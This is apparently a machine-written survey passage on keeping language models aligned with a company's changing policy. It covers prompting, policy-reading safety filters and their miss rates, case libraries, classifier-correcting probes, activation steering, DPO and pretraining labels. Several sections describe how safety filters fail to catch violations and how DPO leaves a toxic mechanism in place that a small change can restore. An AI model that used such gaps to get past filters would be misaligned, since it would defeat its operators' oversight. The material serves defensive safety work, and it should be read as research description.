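It therefore broke about 21% of the rules that went against habit and 6% of the others. Calculated the same way, the average gap between the two groups is about 12 percentage points.

Habit may not fully explain the gap, because rules that oppose a model's usual behaviour may also be harder to carry out, and the researchers did not match the two groups of rules for difficulty. They also chose the 60 jobs partly because these separated the models in earlier tests, which may make failures look more common than they are in everyday work. Another language model, GPT-5.2, helped decide most of the verdicts. Still, every model showed the gap, and it remained when the researchers compared only the cases in which all 12 models received a clear verdict.

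Where a company puts its rule also matters. In a smaller experiment with nine models, agents given conflicting rules prioritized those in system prompts, project files and user requests over those in descriptions of tools and skills. An agent could therefore follow an old rule accidentally left in the system prompt instead of a new one that appears only in a tool's description.

### Whether larger models and reasoning solve the problem

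The Qwen3.5 results are good evidence for the optimistic view that trained habits stop mattering once a model is capable enough. They compare models within one family, and most of the improvement appears even though the models could not reason in writing. The 2023 finding that instruction tuning makes models stick to old meanings now looks less worrying, at least when a prompt states the new meaning explicitly. The best results on Inverse IFEval also come from reasoning models.

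The opposing view is that habits survive wherever the conflict is less obvious. The results on flawed questions support this, particularly because reasoning made them worse. The results for coding agents also support it. These agents include some of the strongest models in any of these tests, but they still broke about a fifth or more of the rules that went against their habits. Those rules were explicit, but each was one of dozens, and the agents had to remember them while doing something else.

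On this evidence, a large model will probably follow a single, plainly worded rule, even one that reverses what training taught. It complies less reliably when it has to infer the rule, combine it with many others, or estimate something to apply it, as it must when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. For the company with new rules on medical advice, "Never state an exact dose" is therefore a safer instruction than "Be more careful about medicines". The prompt alone is not enough if even one forbidden dose in a thousand answers would be too many.

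The company should also test the prompt on questions for which the old and new rules require different answers. An average over all questions can hide failures on these, but Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate would show them. Since small changes of wording had large effects on the mid-sized Qwen3.5 models, the company should calculate that rate for several versions of the prompt before choosing one.

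## Filters that read the current policy

A prompt will not stop every forbidden answer, so a company may add a filter. This is a separate classifier that judges each request before it reaches the model, or each output before it reaches the user. When the policy changes, the company updates the filter and leaves the generator, the model that writes the answers, unchanged.

Suppose an assistant writes, "Take two 200 mg tablets now, and ask a pharmacist if the pain continues." The company's old policy prohibited only false or dangerous advice, so it allowed this answer. The new policy prohibits exact doses, but allows the usual range if the answer also suggests asking a pharmacist. The answer mentions a pharmacist but states an exact dose, so the filter should now block it.

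### Filters with fixed categories

Many safety classifiers learn a fixed set of categories in training, such as violence or fraud, so they go out of date in the same way as the generator. Such a classifier would pass the answer about tablets under both policies, because an ordinary dose fits none of its categories.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested one such classifier, WildGuard, on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the filter flags). WildGuard scored 0.832 on the standard benchmarks but 0.688 on the custom policies, which it does not read.

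The gap can be much larger. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on requests written to break safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings. When the requests resembled routine professional enquiries, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 3% of the violations and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 4%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 72%, but the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each request. The results show that fixed categories help little with unfamiliar rules, but they don't measure how well a model can find the relevant rule in a long policy.

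### Giving the policy to a reasoning model

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models, with about 20 and 120 billion weights, that read a developer's policy each time they classify a text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the procedure:

1. The software puts the written policy in the system message, with a short instruction about the form of the verdict.
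2. It adds the text to be judged.
3. The model reasons about the text in writing.
4. The model ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

To change the standard, the company replaces the policy in step 1. It can also start from a policy someone else wrote. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies in this format.

With the old policy in the system message, the model should pass the answer about tablets. With the new one, it should detect the exact dose and block the answer. A likely mistake is to apply the exception for ranges because of the word "pharmacist".

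Sreedhar and colleagues measured how much the written reasoning helps by training Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety data with and without it. On custom policies, the version with reasoning scored 0.878 and the version without it scored 0.845. Most of the gain came from a test whose policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game. The version without reasoning still did far better than WildGuard, probably because it had the policy in its input, although the two also have different base models.

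According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better than policy-reading models on complex tasks. A company with a stable rule and thousands of labelled examples may therefore prefer to train a classifier. A policy-reading model is more useful when a rule is new and hardly any labels exist.

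### SafePyramid: long policies and invented terms

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, set a harder task. The model receives a conversation and a full policy, and must list every rule that the chatbot broke. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- Level 0 has about 16 independent rules. Some concern what happened in the conversation, while others only share its topic.
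- Level 1 has about 29 rules. It adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter.
- Level 2 has about 33 rules. It rewrites the level 1 policy within a fictional regulatory framework, with invented terms and definitions.

In one conversation, a user wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. A level 0 rule prohibits the chatbot from designing a database for this. At level 1, an exception waives that rule if the user says a boss is pushing for the database, but the chatbot must then warn that someone needs to verify the boss's authority. At level 2, if the user claims to be exempt from the law, the conversation enters "Contested Standing". To resolve the claim, the chatbot must carry out a "Containment Verification", in which it asks for proof and the user supplies it. A model can't know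 these terms from training, so it has to learn them from the policy.

The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4% | 30.6% | 12.4% |
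| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2% | 31.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same average score, and GPT-5.5 leads on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

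Exact match is a strict measure, because one wrong rule makes the whole list count as wrong. The benchmark also reports a disagreement rate, which is the number of wrongly included or omitted rules divided by the number of rules in either the model's list or the correct one. For GPT-5.5, this rate was 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% at the three levels. If omissions and false alarms are equally common, the model made about 0.6, 1.0 and 2.5 mistakes per conversation, or 3.7%, 3.6% and 7.5% of all the rules in the policy.

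On this estimate, longer policies may explain most of the drop from level 0 to level 1, because they give the model more chances to go wrong. The error rate doubles at level 2. The invented terms are the obvious cause, but level 2 also has more conditional rules and inputs that are about 50% longer.

Some of the errors may be in the labels. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models set the labels. Experts who checked a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels. If even 1% of the remaining labels were wrong, about 28% of the level 2 lists would contain a mistake. The researchers did not test people on the task, so nobody knows what score a trained moderator would get.

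The gpt-oss-safeguard models almost never succeeded at levels 1 and 2. They did much better when the researchers asked them about one rule at a time and arranged the relevant parts of the policy for them. The larger model's exact-match rate rose from 2.0% to 42.3% at level 1, but reached only 8.0% at level 2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 gained little from this change, since its average score hardly moved. But the average combines a gain at level 1, where exact matches rose from 35.3% to 51.5%, with a loss at level 0, where they fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. Checking rules separately therefore seems worthwhile when they depend on each other, provided someone has worked out which rules belong together.

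Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting also helped with the harder policies. Its softer score rose by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2, but barely changed at level 0.

The models' typical errors are ones that human readers also make. At level 0, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. At level 1, they often applied an exception after seeing one phrase that resembled its condition. A filter that passed the answer about tablets because it mentioned a pharmacist would be making the level 1 error.

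### Keeping a library of decided cases

A filter can also follow a policy without reading it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, a system from the social media company Xiaohongshu that judges each post by comparing it with earlier decisions:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the post's topic, main claim, manner of expression and most suspicious phrases.
2. A second model turns this description into a list of numbers, so that similar posts have similar lists.
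3. The software retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library.
4. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the post. Every case has its own threshold for this, and cases with subtler warning signs have higher ones.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

When the policy changes, moderators use searches to find the cases it affects, then correct their labels. Both models stay frozen.

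Suppose 11 cases are similar enough to the answer about tablets to vote. Seven state exact doses, and four give ranges and mention a pharmacist. Under the old policy, all 11 are labelled "pass". After the change, moderators relabel the seven that state exact doses, and the filter blocks the answer by seven votes to four. But if the moderators' search misses two of the seven, the filter passes the answer by six votes to five.

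Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts that moderators had sorted into four levels of hostility between men and women. New exemptions, such as one for factual accounts of a single person, then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The figures below are averages over the four levels.

| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
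| Fine-tuned classifier | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Model given the policy in its prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |

The comparison with the fine-tuned classifier may be unfair. CaseLaw had thousands of corrected labels, and the paper does not say whether the researchers retrained the classifier on them. A classifier that judges 77% of posts correctly and keeps its old verdicts after a fifth of the labels change will still be right on roughly 62%, plus a few posts where its old mistakes happen to match the new labels. The classifier was actually right on about 65%, which is close to what one would expect without retraining. The experiment shows that relabelling cases works, but not that it works better than training on the same labels.

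The model with the policy in its prompt did poorly, which suggests that examples can convey fine distinctions better than a written rule. But the library has to be large. CaseLaw's average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000. A rule about something entirely new may have no similar cases. The frozen description could also leave out the detail a new rule depends on, such as whether a dose is exact.

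### Correcting a fixed classifier

A company that already runs a fixed classifier can keep it and add a small corrector. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose one that works as follows:

1. The classifier labels a request and its response "safe" or "unsafe".
2. The software reads the classifier's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers.
3. A simple statistical model, called a probe, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct under the company's policy.
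4. If the probability is below 0.5, the software reverses the verdict.

Safe and unsafe verdicts have separate probes because a wrong safe verdict misses a violation, while a wrong unsafe verdict blocks something harmless. Using separate probes improved agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons with a single shared probe.

The classifier calls the answer about tablets "safe" under both policies. Under the old policy, the probe might estimate a 97% chance that this verdict is correct, so the software allows the answer. The company then relabels stored answers under the new policy and refits the probe. If the estimate falls to 20%, the software blocks the answer. This can work only if the classifier's internal state differs between answers with exact doses and answers with ranges, even though its verdict is the same for both.

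Sandoval and Topcu tested the corrector with three classifiers on two datasets. It raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations, with gains ranging from 1.3 points (93.2% to 94.5%) to 13.3 points (78.7% to 92.0%). It caught between 29% and 81% of the violations the classifiers had missed. In the combination with the largest gain, it also raised the share of harmless items blocked from 1.8% to 8.8%.

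A more direct test of a changed policy added a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had never learned this rule. On one dataset, the corrector raised the share of these violations they caught to within two points of the share they caught for familiar rules. On the other dataset, both classifiers improved but still caught a smaller share of these violations than of familiar ones.

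The policy labels came from another language model, GPT-5 Nano. The corrector is therefore a fast imitation of a filter that reads the policy, and it can learn that filter's mistakes. When the researchers scored the results against human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six combinations.

The system also has an alarm that needs no labels and goes off when the probes flag more verdicts as doubtful. It detected all 100 simulated arrivals of a new kind of harmful content, but these were cases of distribution shift. The alarm does not go off when a company rewrites its policy while its customers ask the same questions, so the company still has to relabel stored items, as Pinterest does.

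### Learning from user reports

Sometimes nobody has written down the standard that users expect. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) built a filter for AI agents that learns from reports of its mistakes. A language model turns the reports into general rules, such as one allowing people to share public information. Where similar cases have different correct answers, it also writes narrower rules. The software adds the relevant rules to the filter's prompt, and the filter's weights stay the same.

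One mistaken report could produce a bad general rule, so the software counts the later reports that support or contradict each rule. It uses these counts to calculate a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right, and the filter uses the rule only if this estimate exceeds a threshold. For example, if the estimate is set so that the true rate has only a 10% chance of being lower, it would be 0.32 for a rule with one supporting report and 0.79 for a rule with nine, assuming no reports contradict either rule.

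In simulations on three benchmarks, learning raised the average F1 score from 0.818 to 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels, the score was 0.917 with the cautious estimate and 0.854 without it.

The correct answers in these simulations never changed. If standards did change, the same caution could make the filter slow to drop outdated rules. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter would need more than a dozen contradicting reports to drop a rule with 30 supporting ones. A company that knows its policy has changed should delete the affected rules instead of waiting for complaints. It should also check that the complaints reflect its policy, since users may report an answer just because they dislike it.

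### Vague rules, new rules and withheld answers

A filter can't make a vague policy precise. If the new rule were "Be more careful about medicines", a model could reasonably pass or block the answer about tablets. SafePyramid provides little evidence about this problem because its reviewers removed the ambiguous cases they found. Labelled examples can help when people recognise a bad answer more easily than they can define one, but only if the labellers agree.

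Lu and colleagues note that small changes in a policy's wording can change a language model's verdict on the same content. Before adopting the new wording, a company can run stored answers through the filter with the old and new versions and check that the verdicts change only where it intended them to.

Rules unlike those seen in training remain difficult. Zhao and colleagues trained their own filter, BabelGuard-7B, in two stages and held back a tenth of the rules until the second. After that stage, it did about as well on these rules as on the earlier ones, but by then it had trained on both. The researchers consider judgment under an entirely new regulatory system an open problem.

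These filters also take time and computation. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, a filter without reasoning took 0.019 seconds per item. Full reasoning increased that by 171%, to about 0.05 seconds. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 35%, but lowered the F1 score on custom policies from 0.878 to 0.854. Larger models and longer policies require more time and computation, and checking 33 rules separately takes 33 calls per item.

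Even an accurate filter can only withhold a bad answer. Suppose the generator breaks the new rule in 300 of 1,000 medical answers, and the filter catches 90% of these while wrongly blocking 5% of the rest. It blocks 305 answers, and 30 of the 695 that users receive (about 4%) still break the rule. The other 305 users get no answer, although most of them asked questions that the policy allows the assistant to answer.

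The company could have the generator try again after each block, using the filter as a pass-or-fail scorer. As with any scorer, this works only if the generator produces acceptable answers often enough. If the generator states an exact dose nearly every time someone asks about a particular medicine, the filter will keep blocking its answers, and the company will have to change the generator's prompt or the generator itself.

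## Steering activations compared with further training

When prompts and filters are not enough, a company may have to change how the model works internally, either by shifting its activations while it writes (activation steering) or by training it further.

### How steering works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer hands the next a list of numbers, called activations (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium). Many qualities of text, including toxicity, seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. To find the direction for toxicity, researchers run the model on toxic and non-toxic text, average the activations for each group, and subtract the non-toxic average from the toxic one. During generation, the software then shifts the activations away from toxicity at every token:

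new activations = old activations − α × v,

where v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and α is the steering strength. The weights do not change, and setting α to 0 restores the original model.

Suppose a model has only two activations. Their averages are (5, 4) on toxic text and (1, 1) on non-toxic text. The difference is (4, 3), and scaling it to length 1 gives the toxicity direction, v = (0.8, 0.6). If the activations are (4, 2) while the model writes a reply, their position along v is 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4. Subtracting αv with α = 3 changes the activations to (1.6, 0.2) and lowers their position along v to 1.4.

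If the second number represents informality, the shift also lowers it from 2 to 0.2, unintentionally making the reply much more formal. The size of this side effect is α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, here 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

Some overlap is unavoidable because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, measured as the absolute value of the cosine. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least

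√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

The lowest achievable overlap is 0.5 for three features in two dimensions and 0.43 for 12 features in four dimensions, but the overlap need not be equal for all features. The researchers trained tiny models with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequences and varied how often some of them appeared. Rare sequences had the most entangled directions, and as they became more common, their entanglement fell toward the average for the others. If language models behave in the same way, removing toxic text from the training data would leave toxicity entangled with unrelated features and therefore harder to steer.

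The overlap between steering directions explains only part of the side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviours and measured the effect on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, but overlap explained at most 23% of the variation. Some pairs of behaviours had opposite effects on each other. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot explain this difference. Steering could also affect refusals even when its direction overlapped little with the direction for refusing requests. A company therefore has to test a steered model on the other behaviours it cares about.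 *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes choosing the least disruptive shift that still achieves a set amount of steering, which may reduce side effects.

Steering also seems better suited to broad qualities than to exact rules. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that it could match or beat prompting when the target was broad, but fell further behind as the target became more specific. Steering is therefore more promising for a forum that wants less abuse than for a company that allows a range of doses but forbids an exact one. Increasing the steering strength does not necessarily help. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found that the desired trait became stronger and then weaker as the strength increased. Steering also requires access to the activations, so a company whose supplier returns only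 text cannot use it.

### Olmo models trained on 4chan

Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to find out whether toxic training data make toxicity easier to steer. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, and added posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The 4chan share of the data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

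The added posts made the models better at recognising toxicity, and a moderate amount also improved their general knowledge. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. On average, these classifiers were slightly more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the clean one, and more of them were very accurate. The number of very accurate classifiers matters because the researchers steered only the 30 most suitable heads.

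The researchers tested steering at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). They compared it against a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. Cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text measured how much each method damaged the model's predictions.

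| Remedy | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
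| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without a remedy, but less toxic on both tests with any of the six remedies. Training on unwanted text made it easier to change the objective later, whether by steering, prompting or DPO. Supervised fine-tuning benefited least. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

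Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, and so its perplexity from 13.7 to 25.3. The same setting raised the clean model's perplexity only from 13.5 to 17.8. This is surprising if 4chan data make the toxicity direction less entangled, since steering should then have fewer unintended effects. One possible reason is that the same nominal strength moved the 10% model's activations further.

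Comparing results with a similar loss is therefore fairer. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model give losses of 2.85 and 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 10% model scores 8.2 and the clean model 19.8, a large advantage for the 10% model. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the 10% model scores 14.3 and the clean model 13.3, so the advantage disappears. Weak steering gives stronger evidence for the 4chan data. It brings the 10% model to 16.3 on ToxiGen and 20.1 on *RealToxicityPrompts* with a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scores 28.3 and 20.4 with a higher loss of 2.72.

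The table is weaker evidence that steering is better than further training, because the steering was aimed at toxicity while the fine-tuning and DPO used general collections of instructions and preferences. Even so, DPO on the 10% model did better on *RealToxicityPrompts* than medium steering, with a lower loss. A company that trained on examples of its own new standard might do better still.

### Further training and steering in 2020

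An older comparison did use training meant to reduce toxicity. Gehman and colleagues applied several methods to GPT-2 and measured how often a prompt led to at least one toxic output.

| Remedy | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Further training with toxicity labels | 84% | 44% |
| Banning a list of offensive words | 81% | 43% |
| Favouring tokens typical of non-toxic text | 80% | 39% |
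| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

Banning words achieved little, because text can be abusive without containing a banned word. Further training on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents worked much better and barely affected the model's predictions, raising perplexity on web text from 18.0 to 18.6.

PPLM, an early form of steering, appears to have done best. It uses a toxicity classifier to calculate small changes to the activations that would lower the predicted toxicity, rather than using a fixed direction. This calculation is repeated several times during generation, so one output took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2. Steering with a fixed direction avoids nearly all of this computation.

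The comparison also favours PPLM. Because it was so slow, the researchers drew only 10 outputs per prompt, while the other methods had 25 chances to produce something toxic. If every non-toxic prompt were equally risky, a rate of 17% over 10 outputs would become

1 − (1 − 0.17)^2.5 ≈ 37%

over 25. Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 17% and 37%, and further training's 23% might be better or worse. PPLM also ran on a larger version of GPT-2 with a different sampling method. The results do show that both approaches beat word bans by a wide margin, but they do not show which of the two is better.

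### What further training leaves in place

The model trained on non-toxic documents still wrote toxic text for many prompts, so Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully forget what it learned in pretraining. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this question by examining the internals of GPT-2 medium. Part of each layer adds up thousands of stored vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the current text triggers it. Some of these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely.

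The researchers trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's weights had hardly changed, including the stored vectors that promote toxicity. Many tiny changes across the earlier layers together shifted the activations away from the region that triggers those vectors. DPO had bypassed the toxic mechanism without removing it, which the researchers confirmed by restoring the original toxicity with a small change to the model.

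DPO resembles steering, except that it builds the shift into the weights. The two methods also gave similar results. Subtracting a toxicity direction from the activations lowered the toxicity score by 46%, to 0.245, while DPO lowered it by 54%. Perplexity rose by about the same amount, from 21.7 to 23.6 with steering and to 23.3 with DPO.

The study covers one small model and one training method. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original probabilities kept the changes small, so training without it might change the model differently. Because the mechanism survives training, a publisher that relaxes its rules to let villains in novels swear may find that the model still can, but a company that needs abuse to be impossible cannot rely on this kind of training.

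Further training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless material, such as mathematics problems and science questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and freezes the original ones. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses.

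Further training sometimes made models safer and sometimes made them less safe. After training on mathematics, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.1% to 6.9% in Llama 8B but fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen 4B. Harmfulness generally rose early in training and fell again later, so a company that stops early to save money may stop while harmfulness is still high. The effect also depended on the test used. After mathematics training, Llama 8B was safer than before on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

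Some of the apparent damage was a measurement error. Training on multiple-choice science questions seemed to raise Qwen 4B's rate of harmful responses to 48.7%, but the model had started to answer unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A company that retrains a model on its new medical rules should therefore also test the model on the rules that have not changed, and read some of the responses before trusting the scores.

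Steering may also help to limit what further training changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes adding the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. For example, if the activations are already shifted toward rudeness, training on blunt medical answers is less likely to make the weights themselves produce rudeness. Developers remove the added direction when training ends.

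### Labelling text during pretraining

Developers can also prepare a model for later changes by labelling its pretraining text, so that it learns from bad text without having to imitate it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, given the marker. To get non-toxic text, the software starts the output with the "good" marker.

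The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining, and the model did about as well on other tasks. Introducing the markers late was less effective. In a similar experiment on leaks of personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers from the start and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway through training. This may explain why further training with toxicity labels did so little in 2020 for GPT-2, which saw labels on only a small number of documents, after pretraining.

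Labels reduce toxicity more on some benchmarks than on others. Li and colleagues tested two other labelling methods, which write each text's toxicity into the training data as a number or a sentence. These lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but its RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

A label can also help the software choose among outputs. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning marker at scattered points in unsafe training text. During beam search, the software drops any beam for which the model assigns a high probability to the marker as the next token. The model's own predictions therefore score the outputs, and the operator can switch this filtering on or off without retraining.

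Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the timing of these interventions on models with 1.7 billion weights. Beam search with the warning marker gave the safest results when the marker had been in the data from the start. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were trained on safe text only for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, before the marked and rewritten unsafe text was introduced. Models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe. This agrees with the 4chan result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to unsafe text, because the other models were also trained on examples of refusals.

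None of these studies changed the standard after training. Labels should help when the new standard follows a distinction that the developers labelled, as when a forum with a model trained on toxicity labels becomes stricter about abuse. A toxicity label would not help with a new rule about exact doses, because text that gives exact doses need not be toxic. Developers could label many properties in advance, since scoring text takes little compute compared with pretraining, according to Korbak and colleagues, but they would have to guess which properties will matter. Most companies that use a model did not pretrain it, so they cannot choose which properties are labelled.

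### When retraining pays

A company with a finished model has to compare the one-off cost of further training with the running cost of steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) describes full fine-tuning as reliable on its target task, but it is expensive, needs a lot of data and is hard to reverse, whereas steering is easy to switch off. LoRA is cheaper than full fine-tuning, and the company can later remove the weights it adds.

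A single training run may be a small part of the cost of further training. Klein and Nabi (2024) used LoRA to make Mistral 7B less toxic in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, and a run took about an hour and a half on one mid-range GPU. The whole project, including the search for good settings, used an estimated 2,500 GPU hours. A company also has to pay for examples of the new standard and for tests of the retrained model.

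Suppose retraining costs $20,000: $2,500 for GPU time, $8,000 for labelled examples and $9,500 for tests. Keeping the model frozen costs $2,000 for a new prompt and some tests. (All costs in this example are invented.) In both cases, the company generates answers until a filter accepts one, and each attempt costs $0.002, including the filter. If the model's coverage is c, an accepted answer takes 1/c attempts on average. Retraining raises coverage to 0.95. It pays for itself once the number of answers served exceeds

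(20,000 − 2,000) / (0.002 × (1/c − 1/0.95)).

| Coverage of the frozen model | Attempts per answer | Extra cost per 1,000 answers | Answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | $0.39 | 46 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | $1.89 | 9.5 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | $17.89 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | $197.89 | 91,000 |

A company has to recover the cost of retraining before its standard changes again, because a new standard may require new training. If it serves a million answers a month and revises its rules every six months, it can spread the cost over 6 million answers, and retraining pays for itself if the frozen model's coverage is below about 0.39. If it revises its rules every month, coverage has to be below about 0.10.

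A better prompt or moderate steering changes the result by raising the frozen model's coverage. If steering raised coverage from 0.1 to 0.5 at negligible cost, the break-even point would move from 1 million answers to 9.5 million. The company should also count any loss of quality from steering, which the table leaves out, and the delay when users wait for ten attempts.

Average coverage can hide how many attempts the difficult questions need. Suppose coverage is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half. Average coverage is 0.5, but the average number of attempts is (1.1 + 10)/2, or about 5.6, compared with 2 if coverage were 0.5 for every question. The break-even point therefore falls from 9.5 million answers to 2 million. The company could also train a small set of LoRA weights for the difficult questions only and leave the model as it is for the rest.

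If the frozen model almost never answers some questions acceptably, the company may also struggle to collect acceptable samples for preference training. It would then need people to write good answers for the model to learn from, which would add to the $8,000 for examples.
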